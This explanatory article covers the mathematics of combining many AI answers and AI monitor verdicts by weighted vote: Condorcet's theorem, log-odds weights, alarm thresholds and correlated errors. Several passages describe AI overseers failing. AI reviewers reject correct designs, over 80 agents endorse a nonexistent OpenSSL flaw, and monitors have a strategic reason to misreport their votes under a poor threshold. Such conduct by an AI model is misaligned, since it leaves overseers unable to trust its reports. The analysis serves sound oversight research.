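# Weighted voting over many AI answers and many AI overseers

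## What is being combined, and why a vote can help

Weighted voting over AI answers turns several fallible replies into one decision. Someone asks an AI model the same question many times, or asks many models to judge the same piece of work, and then counts the replies. The vote is weighted if some replies count for more than others, because they come from a more reliable source or carry a higher score. The practice is a few years old, but the theory comes from social choice, the study of how groups turn individual judgments into a collective one. It goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how likely a majority is to be right.

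A voter is anything whose verdict is counted. It can be one reply from a model, a whole model, or an AI overseer, which is a model that judges or monitors another system's output and approves it, rejects it or raises an alarm. Whether a vote beats a single reply, and whether unequal weights beat equal ones, depends largely on how often each voter is right and whether the voters go wrong on the same questions.

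### Samples, scores and verdicts

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of 8,500 school maths problems for testing language models. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets 6. Suppose a model attempts the problem seven times. Its output is partly random, so the seven solutions, or samples, differ: three give 6, two count a batch as one dozen and give 3, one leaves out three of the batches and gives 1.5, and one makes a division error and gives 8. No answer has more than half of the votes, so a majority vote returns nothing. A plurality vote, which picks the answer with the most votes, returns 6.

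Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) named this procedure self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. It samples one model many times on one question and returns the most common final answer. They reasoned that a hard problem usually has several correct routes to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. The method needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or option letters.

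The same seven samples can also go to a verifier, a model that scores how likely a candidate answer is to be correct. To train theirs, Cobbe and colleagues had another model write 100 solutions to each training problem, marked every solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and taught the verifier to predict the mark. (Some solutions reach the right number by bad reasoning, and the verifier learned from those as if they were sound.) On a new problem they drew 100 samples and returned the one with the highest score, a rule now known as best-of-N. Here is how invented scores might fall on Beth's cookies:

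| Final answer | Samples | Verifier scores | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.9, 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Best-of-N returns 3, because the verifier gave one wrong solution the highest score. Adding up the scores for each answer returns 6. This is a weighted vote, with the verifier's scores as the weights. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares it with best-of-N and a plain count. A plain count fails when the samples converge on a wrong answer. Best-of-N can find a correct answer that is rare among the samples, but the risk that a wrong one gets the highest score grows with the number of samples. No rule for choosing among the samples helps if all of them are wrong.

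Overseers make a simpler choice, between approving and rejecting. For example, five AI monitors might each review a piece of code written by another AI system, with three rejections enough to block it. The speaker in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on overseeing AI agents, asks for "an ensemble of monitors" like this. The oldest theory covers this two-option case. A monitor can err by passing bad code or by blocking good code, and it may be good at avoiding one error but bad at avoiding the other.

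### Condorcet's jury theorem

A voter's competence is the probability that its verdict is correct. Condorcet's theorem applies to majority votes between two options. If all voters have the same competence, above one half, and err independently, then adding voters (keeping the number odd) makes the majority more likely to be correct, and this probability approaches one as the number of voters grows.

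There also has to be a correct answer, as there is when the question is whether a program leaks a password. Judgments of taste may not have one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out. Independence means that one voter's mistake carries no information about whether another has made one. Theorists usually require this only once the true answer is fixed, and call it conditional independence. For example, among pieces of code that really are faulty, knowing that one monitor missed the fault should not change the odds that the next one misses it. In Barnett's translation in *The French Connection*, Condorcet describes voters who are "equally right-minded and with equal insight", do not influence one another and vote in good faith. Condorcet knew that these assumptions were generous. He gave a later part of his book to unequal, influenced and dishonest voters,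 and called that work necessary for applying the theory in practice.

If three independent voters each have a competence of 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is 0.784. For any odd number N of independent voters with competence p, the majority's accuracy is the sum of C(N, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(N − h) over every h larger than N/2, where C(N, h) is the number of ways to choose which h voters are right.

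| Voters | Majority correct, competence 0.7 | Majority correct, competence 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 12.6% |

Adding two voters to a group of three shows why larger groups are more accurate. The extra votes can change the result only if the first three split two to one. In 18.9% of cases the first three are wrong by one vote, and the new voters correct the result if both are right, which happens 49% of the time. In 44.1% of cases the first three are right by one vote, and the new voters overturn the correct result if both are wrong, which happens 9% of the time. The corrections come to 9.3% of all cases and the new errors to 4.0%, so accuracy rises by 5.3 points. Each further pair adds less, but accuracy still approaches 100% quickly when the voters are good. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) note in *Thirteen Theorems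 in Search of the Truth* that a majority vote among 13 voters with a competence of 0.8 is right more than 99% of the time.

The margin of a vote is also evidence of whether the majority is right. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) consider 14 independent advisers who are each right with probability 0.7. Before anyone sees the votes, the majority has a 93.8% chance of being right. After an 8–6 split, that chance falls to 84.5%.

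When voters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate, as the right-hand column of the table shows. If each voter is right 30% of the time, the majority is right less often than any one of them, and its accuracy falls towards zero as the number of voters grows. At exactly one half, extra voters change nothing. AI overseers may be right less than half the time on some kinds of case. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested 12 models as reviewers of hardware designs written in code and found that they seldom accepted a faulty design but often rejected a correct one. The weakest rejected more than half of all correct designs. A reviewer can therefore be good at catching faults and still be wrong about most correct designs. If five independent reviewers each reject a correct design 60% of the time, their majority will reject it 68% of the time.

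With more than two options, voters can be right less than half the time and a vote can still help. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites List and Goodin's 2001 result that a plurality vote among independent, equally competent voters converges on the truth if each voter is more likely to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one. So if a model answers the question about Beth's cookies correctly three times in seven, the right answer can still get the most votes, provided the wrong answers are spread out enough that none is as common as the right one.

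### Where AI voters depart from the theorem

AI voters are rarely equally good. Suppose three independent models have competences, or probabilities of being right, of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Their majority is right 79.2% of the time, so anyone who knew which model was best should use it alone. Equal votes ignore what is known about the voters, which is the basic case for weights. Berend and Sapir recount in *Between the expert and majority rules* that when the competences are known and the voters are independent, the best rule for choosing between two options is a weighted majority in which a voter with competence p has weight log(p/(1−p)).

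AI voters also make the same mistakes, which is a deeper problem. Suppose two monitors are each wrong on 30% of cases. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 9%. If they are both wrong on 20%, their errors are correlated, and the second monitor corrects the first much less often than its accuracy would suggest. This can happen without either monitor copying the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia stresses that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another but still leaves them with the same evidence, concepts and misleading witness. Models trained on much the same text are in a similar position.

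The effect is large where researchers have measured it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, against 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. The paper attributes the shortfall to shared errors. They probably explain much of it, but weak members also drag down an equal vote, and a comparison with the best model alone cannot separate the two causes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) is a cleaner test, because it compares a panel of nine AI judges with a simulation of the same judges voting independently. The real panel did worse than the simulated one and was worth only two independent votes. In the mathematical model of *State-dependent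 error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), positive dependence leaves some error in even the largest committee.

Repeated samples from one model are, in one sense, an ideal jury. As Sasahara and colleagues observe, if the question, prompt and settings stay fixed, the samples are independent draws with exactly the same competence. But that competence is specific to the question, and on a two-option question where it is below one half, adding samples makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A model's average score doesn't show this. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time on two thirds of such questions and 20% of the time on the rest averages 70%. The table above gives 83.7% for five samples at that average, but the actual figure is 68.5%, slightly worse than a single sample, because the vote loses more on the hard questions than it gains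 on the easy ones.

Real AI reviewers can repeat a mistake when sampled again. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) resampled 167 reviews in which AI reviewers had wrongly rejected correct programs. Only 28 of the new reviews accepted the program, and the other 139 wrongly rejected it again.

Finally, someone has to estimate each voter's competence from past questions with known answers, a verifier's scores, or how often the voter sides with the majority. Grofman and colleagues report a theorem of Feld's that justifies the last method for independent voters. The method can go badly wrong when voters share errors, because a voter who makes every popular mistake also agrees with the majority and so gets a high competence estimate.

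Estimates based on scores depend on calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the verdicts given a probability of 80% should be right. Without adjustment, different monitors' scores are not on a common scale. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models rated the severity of failures in coding sessions from 1 to 10. Some were systematically harsher than others, so a 7 from one model may not mean the same as a 7 from another.

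Weighting votes by wrong estimates of competence can be less accurate than weighting them equally. Suppose three voters each have competence 0.7. If someone mistakes one of them for an expert and gives it three votes, that voter decides every question alone, and accuracy drops from 78.4% to 70%. Choosing the members of a panel also depends on estimates. In *RTLReviewBench*, the best trio of reviewers, picked with hindsight, reached 98.2%. A trio chosen on one part of the data and scored on another reached 97.4%, the same as the best single model.

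### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem holds for every panel that meets its assumptions, but whether a particular panel meets them has to be measured. Researchers can do this with controlled experiments on questions with known answers, where they can mark each vote right or wrong and compute competence, correlation and the gain from any set of weights. The results hold for the models, prompts and questions used, and real work may be harder or may include people trying to fool the monitors. Observing systems in use can catch failures that no one thought to test for, but it seldom gives a failure rate, because nobody has checked the right answer for most of what these systems handle. For example, *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes more than 80 AI agents, some of them assigned to attack the finding, unanimously endorsing a security flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that did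 not exist. This would be almost impossible if the agents voted independently and each was right more than half the time, but a single case doesn't show how often it happens.

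## What is proved about voters who err independently

When voters choose between two options and err independently with known competences, Bayes' rule gives log(p/(1−p)) as the best weight for a voter with competence p. The same calculation shows when equal weights do just as well, how much evidence a monitor's silence provides, and how confident to be when a panel is divided.

### Where the log-odds weight comes from

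Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and each is equally likely to be right before anyone votes. A model with a competence of 0.8 votes for A, and two models with competences of 0.7 vote for B. If A is right, the first model is right and the other two are wrong, so the probability of these three votes is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.072. If B is right, the probability of the same votes is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.098. Because the options started out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives B a 0.098 / (0.072 + 0.098) = 57.6% chance of being right.

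Independence is what allows the multiplication. For a panel of any size, dividing one product by the other gives the odds of A against B:

(product of p/(1−p) over the voters for A) ÷ (product of p/(1−p) over the voters for B)

Here p/(1−p) is the odds that a voter with competence p is right, which is 4 for a competence of 0.8 and 2.33 for 0.7. Logarithms turn the products into sums. A is therefore more likely than B exactly when log(p/(1−p)), added up over A's voters, comes to more than it does over B's. This is the log-odds weight. The base of the logarithm doesn't matter, because changing it rescales every weight by the same factor. In natural logarithms:

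| Competence | Odds of being right | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |

A voter who is right half the time gets zero weight. A voter who is right 30% of the time gets a negative weight, so its vote for A counts as evidence for B, and it is as useful as a voter who is right 70% of the time.

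Several people found this rule separately. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, proved it for groups whose members share a goal but differ in ability, such as three department heads who manage a firm. Lloyd Shapley had proved it in 1979, and it appears in Shapley and Grofman (1984), *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*. Shapley and Grofman write that they learned only afterwards that engineers and computer scientists already had the mathematics, in a 1961 thesis on building reliable digital systems from redundant parts and in later work on pattern recognition. In machine learning, the same rule is called naive Bayes.

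The log-odds vote is also the best of all rules, including rules that are not weighted votes at all. A rule for combining votes is only a list of which answer to return for each possible pattern of votes. Three voters choosing between two options can produce eight patterns, so there are 256 such lists. The panel with competences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 can divide in four ways:

| How the panel divides | Probability that it divides this way and the side with the 0.8 voter is right | Probability that it divides this way and the other option is right |
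|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 0.392 | 0.018 |
| The 0.8 voter and one 0.7 voter against the other | 0.168 | 0.042 |
| The same, with the 0.7 voters swapped | 0.168 | 0.042 |
| The 0.8 voter against both 0.7 voters | 0.072 | 0.098 |

Each row can add at most its larger number to any rule's accuracy. A rule that tosses a coin, or that treats A and B differently, adds an amount between the row's two numbers. The log-odds vote takes the larger number in every row, for a total accuracy of 82.6%. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2018) proves the general case in this way, by pairing each pattern of votes with its mirror image. A neural network trained on the same votes could match this accuracy but not exceed it. To do better, it would need information that the votes do not contain, such as the voters' reasoning.

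A voter's weight therefore depends only on its own competence, which surprised Shapley and Grofman. The weight stays the same when better or worse voters join the panel, but the other voters do affect the voter's power, meaning how often its vote decides the result.

### When the weights change the answer

In the table above, the larger number always belongs to the side with more voters. A plain majority would have returned the same answers, so weighting that panel gains nothing. In other panels it gains a little, or leaves one voter in charge:

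| Competences | Best voter alone | Plain majority | Log-odds vote | What the log-odds vote amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 80.0% | 82.6% | 82.6% | A plain majority |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 90.0% | The best voter decides |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 90.0% | 89.0% | 91.7% | The best voter decides unless all four others disagree |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 90.0% | 87.7% | 92.7% | The two best decide if they agree, and otherwise the other three break the tie |

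In the last panel, which is Shapley and Grofman's, three voters who are barely better than a coin flip still add 2.7 points to what either expert achieves alone. But these gains are modest. In all four panels, the better of a plain majority and the best voter comes within three points of the optimum. Choosing the worse of the two can lose much more, as in the second row, where they differ by 10.8 points.

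Nitzan and Paroush (1984) show in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* that one voter decides alone exactly when its weight exceeds the sum of all the other weights. This is easier to check by multiplying odds. A voter who is right with probability 0.9 has odds of 9, while two voters at 0.6 have combined odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so they can never outvote it. Five voters at 0.6 still fall short, with combined odds of 7.6, but six can outvote it, with 11.4. Three voters at 0.7 can also outvote it.

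A plain majority is best when even the weakest possible majority has at least as much total weight as the remaining voters. With five voters, the three lowest weights must add up to at least as much as the two highest. Voters of equal competence always meet this condition. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* (1986) expresses such conditions as inequalities between the weights, and includes those for a majority vote among only the most competent members.

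A small change in one voter's accuracy can change which rule is best for a panel. In Shapley and Grofman's panel, the voters have accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. The best voter should decide alone, which gives 70% accuracy against 67.3% for a majority. If the weakest voter improves to 0.65, a majority becomes best, at 71.9%, and the strongest voter should no longer decide alone, even though its own accuracy has not changed. The weights change smoothly with accuracy, but the rule changes abruptly because it depends only on which groups of voters can win, and a panel has a limited number of possible groups.

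For the same reason, very different weights can give identical results. In the panel of two experts at 0.9 and three other voters at 0.6, suppose each expert has 0.47 of the total weight and each of the others has 0.02. Changing these weights to 0.26 and 0.16 gives the same result for every combination of votes. Rough weights are therefore often good enough, which matters when someone has to estimate the competences.

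### More than two options

Suppose a voter choosing among K options picks the right one with probability p and is equally likely to pick any of the K−1 wrong ones. A vote for an option then has probability p if that option is right and (1−p)/(K−1) if another is. The vote's weight is the log of the ratio of these probabilities, log((K−1)p/(1−p)), which is the log-odds weight when K is 2. The option with the largest total weight wins. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Beyond Majority Voting* that no other way of combining the votes, linear or not, is right more often under these assumptions.

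The weight is positive for any voter who does better than random guessing. A voter who is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight when there are two options, but among four options its weight is log(3 × 0.4/0.6) = log 2, or 0.69. Such voters can add up quickly. If three of them agree on one answer while a voter with a competence of 0.7 picks another, the three outweigh it, by a factor of 8 to 7. Independent voters seldom land on the same wrong option by accident, so their agreement is strong evidence. (The three are still more likely wrong than right in this case, since their answer has a 47% chance against 41% for the rival.)

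Adding options also makes it harder for one voter to decide the outcome alone. With two options, a voter who is right with probability 0.9 always outweighs two voters who are each right with probability 0.6. If those two agree on a different answer, they tie with the stronger voter when there are five options and win when there are six.

When all voters are equally competent and better than random guessing, the rule reduces to a plurality vote. Ai and colleagues point out that this covers repeated samples from one model, where nothing in the votes distinguishes one sample from another. The result justifies weighting samples equally when only the vote counts are known, although the most common answer can still be wrong.

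The assumption that wrong options are equally likely can fail even when the options are shuffled. Ai and colleagues shuffle their order for each question so that a model is equally likely to pick any wrong letter. But shuffling doesn't change the text of the options, and several models can still choose the same tempting wrong one, as the models tested on Colombian law usually did when they were wrong. For voters like these, agreement on an answer is much weaker evidence than the formula implies.

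Questions also vary in difficulty, and Ai and colleagues extend the rule to allow for this. They give each question an easiness and each voter an ability, and set the voter's weight on that question to the product of the two. If voters err independently on each question, easiness scales all their weights equally, so weighting votes by ability alone is best on every question, even when its difficulty is unknown.

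Average accuracy can be a poor guide to ability, however. Suppose that half of a set of two-option questions have an easiness of 0.5 and the other half an easiness of 4. A voter with ability 1 will be right 80.2% of the time and one with ability 2 will be right 86.5% of the time. Weighting by the log-odds of those averages would give the stronger voter only a third more weight than the weaker one, when it should have twice as much. Both voters nearly always get the easy questions right, so including those questions narrows the gap between their averages.

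### Alarms, silence and the cost of errors

A single competence figure also describes a monitor poorly. If 1% of outputs are bad, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time, but its verdicts are worthless. Two numbers describe a monitor better: the hit rate, h, which is the probability of an alarm when the output is bad, and the false-alarm rate, f, which is the probability of an alarm when the output is fine.

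An alarm multiplies the odds that the output is bad by h/f, and silence multiplies them by (1−h)/(1−f). In logarithms, an alarm adds log(h/f) and silence adds log((1−h)/(1−f)), which is negative for a useful monitor. Kontorovich and Avital (2024), in *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error*, write the best rule as the sum of these terms plus the log-odds that the output was bad before anyone looked. Two monitors with similar averages can contribute in very different ways:

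| Monitor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | An alarm multiplies the odds by | Silence multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.6 | 0.01 | 60 | 0.40 |
| Trigger-happy | 0.95 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.07 |

The cautious monitor's alarm adds 4.09, but its silence subtracts only 0.91 because it misses many bad outputs. The trigger-happy monitor's alarms are weak evidence, but when it raises no alarm, the output is probably fine. An equal vote loses this information because it gives both monitors' alarms the same weight, and does the same with their silences.

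Now suppose that five cautious monitors, erring independently, check outputs of which 1% are bad:

| Alarms among five monitors | Chance that the output is bad |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 70.6% |
| 3 | 99.7% |

An output that sets off two alarms is already more likely to be bad than good, so requiring three alarms, a majority, would let through many outputs that are probably bad. Requiring three catches 68.3% of bad outputs. Requiring two catches 91.3% and blocks only about one good output in a thousand. With the same monitors, lowering the threshold from three alarms to two reduces overall errors from 0.32% to 0.18% of all outputs.

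That calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which they seldom are. The best policy is to block an output when the odds that it is bad exceed the harm of blocking a good output divided by the harm of passing a bad one. With these five monitors, a single alarm should be enough if passing a bad output is more than about 62 times as harmful as blocking a good one. Three alarms are needed if blocking a good output is more than 2.4 times as harmful as passing a bad one.

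Nitzan and Paroush's 1984 theorem already has this structure, for voters who are equally good at recognising both options. It adds the logarithms of the prior odds and of the ratio of costs to the sum of the voters' weights. One of their corollaries is that these two terms can be large enough to make the vote pointless. For example, take voters with a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3, and again suppose that 1% of outputs are bad and the two errors cost the same. Even if five such voters all raised an alarm, the output would probably be fine, so someone with only these five should approve everything without asking them. With a sixth voter, a unanimous alarm would be worth acting on.

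*Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) proves that under the best weighted rule, a voter who shares the group's aims and knows how votes will count has no reason to vote against its own evidence, as long as the others vote honestly. This can fail with a badly chosen threshold. It fails for the five cautious monitors when three alarms are needed to block and the two kinds of error are equally bad. A monitor that has found nothing wrong can reason that its vote matters only if exactly two others have raised an alarm, in which case the output is probably bad and it should raise an alarm too. If all five monitors reasoned this way, they would block everything. A poor threshold therefore wastes information and also gives capable voters a reason to misreport.

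All of these thresholds assume that the monitors err independently. If the monitors share mistakes, a second alarm adds less evidence than the first, and the right number of alarms has to be determined by measuring the panel itself.

### How the error falls as a panel grows

For equal voters, the formula for a majority's accuracy is simple enough to compute. A log-odds vote among many unequal voters is harder, since the number of vote patterns doubles with each voter. Berend and Kontorovich therefore looked for a single number that measures a panel's strength. Their committee potential, Φ, is the sum over all voters of (p − ½) × log(p/(1−p)). They assume two equally likely options and known competences, and prove that the probability of a wrong result is

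- at most exp(−Φ/2), and
- at least 3/(4[1 + exp(2Φ + 4√Φ)]).

So the error of the best vote approaches zero if and only if the potential grows without limit. Hoeffding's inequality, the usual tool for such proofs, is too weak for the upper bound. One outstanding voter can dominate the sums in it, and then it can't be used to prove that a panel of excellent voters is nearly always right. Berend and Kontorovich used a sharper inequality that takes each voter's competence into account.

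Each voter adds its own amount to the potential, which is 0.88 at a competence of 0.9, 0.17 at 0.7 and 0.04 at 0.6. By this measure, replacing one voter at 0.9 takes about 22 voters at 0.6. The six voters at 0.6 who outweighed one at 0.9 in the earlier result do so only when they all agree, which they rarely do. Close to one half, a voter's contribution is roughly four times the square of its edge over a coin flip, so a panel whose voters have half the edge needs four times as many of them to reach the same potential.

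The upper bound guarantees an error below 1% with 11 voters of accuracy 0.9, 55 of accuracy 0.7 or 228 of accuracy 0.6. The bounds are loose, so smaller panels are often enough. The panel of one voter at 0.9 and four at 0.7 has a potential of 1.56, which places its error between 0.02% and 45.9%, and its actual error is 8.3%.

Kontorovich and Avital, building on results by two other groups, give a much narrower range for the error. Their upper bound is one half times the product of 2√(p(1−p)) over all voters, where p is a voter's competence. This factor is 0.6 for a competence of 0.9 and 0.92 for a competence of 0.7. The lower bound is the upper bound times exp(−½√S), where S is the sum of the squared weights. For the same panel, the error is between 5.3% and 21.2%.

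They also cover monitors with unequal hit and false-alarm rates, for which they knew of no useful earlier bounds. The upper bound here can still be weak when bad outputs are rare. For the five cautious monitors, it is 3.4%, although the true error is 0.18% and approving every output unchecked would be wrong only 1% of the time.

The lower bound shows that adding voters can stop helping even when each one is better than a coin flip. Suppose the first voter's accuracy exceeds one half by 0.2, the second's by 0.1, and the nth's by 0.2/n. The potential then never exceeds 0.28, and even the best possible vote is wrong at least 25% of the time, however many voters join. The first voter alone is wrong 30% of the time. Someone who builds a panel by adding ever weaker models could reach this limit even if the models err independently.

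### What a split tells an observer

The sum of the weights also determines how confident to be in the result. If all the voters have competence p, opposing votes cancel one for one, and only the margin matters. Sasahara and colleagues give the chance that the majority is right as 1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)^d), where d is the margin in votes. This formula gives the 84.5% for an 8–6 split at a competence of 0.7, since the margin is 2 and the odds are 2.33 × 2.33, or 5.4 to 1. A 10–4 split has a margin of 6, which gives 99.4%.

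This formula uses the margin of the vote but not the number of voters, so an 8–6 split is exactly as convincing as a 2–0 vote. The same holds in principle for a 501–499 split, but nobody should accept that result at face value, because a thousand independent voters with a competence of 0.7 would almost never divide so evenly. Such a split is a sign that the voters are not independent or that the question is much harder than usual.

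If the voters differ in competence, the margin alone does not determine how likely the majority is to be right. In the panel of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, a plain majority always returns the best answer, but a 2–1 majority is right 80% of the time if it includes the 0.8 voter and 57.6% of the time if it does not. An observer can therefore use the weights to decide which answers to check, even when they never change the panel's answer.

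A larger panel is also more likely to show some disagreement, even though its majority is more reliable. Sasahara and colleagues call it visible dissent when at least two voters take each side, so that a lone dissenter does not count. For k voters and q = 1 − p, its probability is 1 − q^(k−1)(kp + q) − p^(k−1)(kq + p). The two subtracted terms are the chances that at most one voter is right and that at most one is wrong. At a competence of 0.7:

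| Advisers | Majority right | At least two votes on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.7% | 44.1% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 66.7% |
| 14 | 93.8% | 95.3% |

With 14 advisers, the panel is both split and right about 89% of the time. Better advisers split less often, but 20 advisers with a competence of 0.9 still show visible dissent in 61% of votes, even though their majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. Someone who treats every split as a warning would therefore distrust many correct answers.

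The smallest panel in which a split is at least as likely as a correct majority has 6 voters when competence (p) is 0.6, 14 when it is 0.7 and 32 when it is 0.75. At 0.8 and above, there is no such size. This is because each added voter multiplies the probability of a near-unanimous vote by roughly p and the probability of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(p(1−p)), and these factors are equal when p is 0.8. Sasahara and colleagues propose testing different ways of showing users a divided panel at sizes around these crossing points. Whether people respond differently at those sizes is an open question.

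Swapping p and 1−p does not change the result of the formula for visible dissent, so advisers who are each right 30% of the time split exactly as often as advisers who are each right 70% of the time. How often a panel disagrees therefore cannot alone show whether its majority tends to be right or wrong.

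## What is proved about voters who make the same mistakes

The log-odds rule adds up votes because independent verdicts are separate pieces of evidence. When voters share mistakes, the sum counts some evidence twice. Changing the weights can't fix this if all pairs of voters share errors to the same degree, but better weights can recover much of what a plain majority vote loses when the panel contains a cluster of near-copies.

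### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Suppose k voters are each right with probability p, and each vote scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The error correlation ρ between two voters is the covariance of their scores divided by the variance of one score, p(1−p). It is 0 for independent voters and 1 for voters who are always wrong on the same cases. The two monitors in the earlier example are each wrong on 30% of cases and both wrong on 20%, so their ρ is (0.20 − 0.3 × 0.3)/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.52.

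The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are k variances of p(1−p) and k(k−1) covariances of ρp(1−p), so the number of correct votes has variance kp(1−p)[1 + (k−1)ρ]. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the share of correct votes:

p(1−p) × [1 + (k−1)ρ] / k

For n independent voters this variance would be p(1−p)/n. The two variances are equal when n = k/(1 + (k−1)ρ), which is the effective number of votes. This number approaches 1/ρ as the panel grows, so with a correlation of 0.1 no panel is worth more than 10 independent voters. Ten voters are worth 5.3, a hundred are worth 9.2 and a thousand are worth 9.9. By the same formula, the two monitors above are worth 1.3 independent voters.

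Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, trace the formula to survey statistics, where several people from one household tell a pollster less than the same number of strangers. They show that the formula also holds when some pairs are more alike than others, as long as ρ is the average over all pairs.

The formula measures the precision of an average, and Bay and Yearick stress that this is the only thing for which it is exact. It does not give the probability that a majority is right. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet’s Jury Theorem*, shows how far apart the two can be. Take three voters who are each right 75% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between every pair. They are worth 2.1 effective votes. If they were independent, their majority would be right 84.4% of the time. With the correlation, it can be right anywhere from 70% to 90% of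 the time:

| Number of voters who are right | Probability in the worst case | Probability in the best case |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 45% |
| 2 | 15% | 45% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| Majority right | 70% | 90% |

In the worst case, wrong votes tend to come in pairs, which is just enough to win. In the best case, they come singly and lose, or in threes, where the third wrong vote does no extra damage. Competences and pairwise correlations are identical in the two columns, so comparing voters two at a time cannot distinguish the two cases. Even when the pairwise correlation is zero, the majority's accuracy can range from 81.3% to 93.8%. An analyst who knows only the correlations has to assume something about the rest. Kaniovski tries three standard assumptions on these voters and gets 78.8%, 80.4% and 84.4%. Under the last assumption, correlation does not lower the majority's accuracy.

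### An error that more voters cannot remove

The accuracy of a large panel depends on the share of questions its voters tend to get wrong. Suppose the voters are interchangeable and their number could grow without limit. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti, which Bay and Yearick apply to repeated samples, then implies that they behave as if each question had its own hidden success rate and each voter were independently right at that rate. An unlimited majority vote is right on every question whose rate is above one half and wrong on every question whose rate is below it. The earlier model averages 70% because it is strong on two thirds of questions and weak on the rest, so an unlimited vote is right 66.7% of the time.

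The success rate should vary because jurors observe one shared body of evidence rather than guilt or innocence itself, as Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. At best, jurors err independently given that evidence. If it is misleading, any added jurors are misled too.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* describes this with a one-factor Gaussian model. Each voter has a score, √ρ × W + √(1−ρ) × ε. All voters share the same W, each has its own ε, and all these variables are independent and standard normal. One can think of W as how misleading the question is. A voter is right if its score falls below Φ⁻¹(p), which happens with probability p. Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

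In a very large panel, half of the private parts lie below zero. More than half of the voters are therefore right exactly when √ρ × W is below Φ⁻¹(p), and the majority is wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

For p = 0.8, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.84. With ρ = 0.5, dividing by √0.5 gives 1.19, and the probability is 11.7%. Adding voters reduces the error from 20% to about 12% and no further:

| Voters with competence 0.8 | Majority wrong, independent | Majority wrong, score correlation 0.5 |
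|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 16.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 14.7% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 13.5% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 12.4% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 11.7% |

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that in this model no rule for combining votes can get below this floor, even with unlimited votes, assuming that errors are equally common whichever answer is right. Getting below it takes voters who are less alike, or information that the votes do not contain. At the score correlations that *State-dependent error correlations* measured between open models from different families, between 21% and 90% of a single voter's error would remain.

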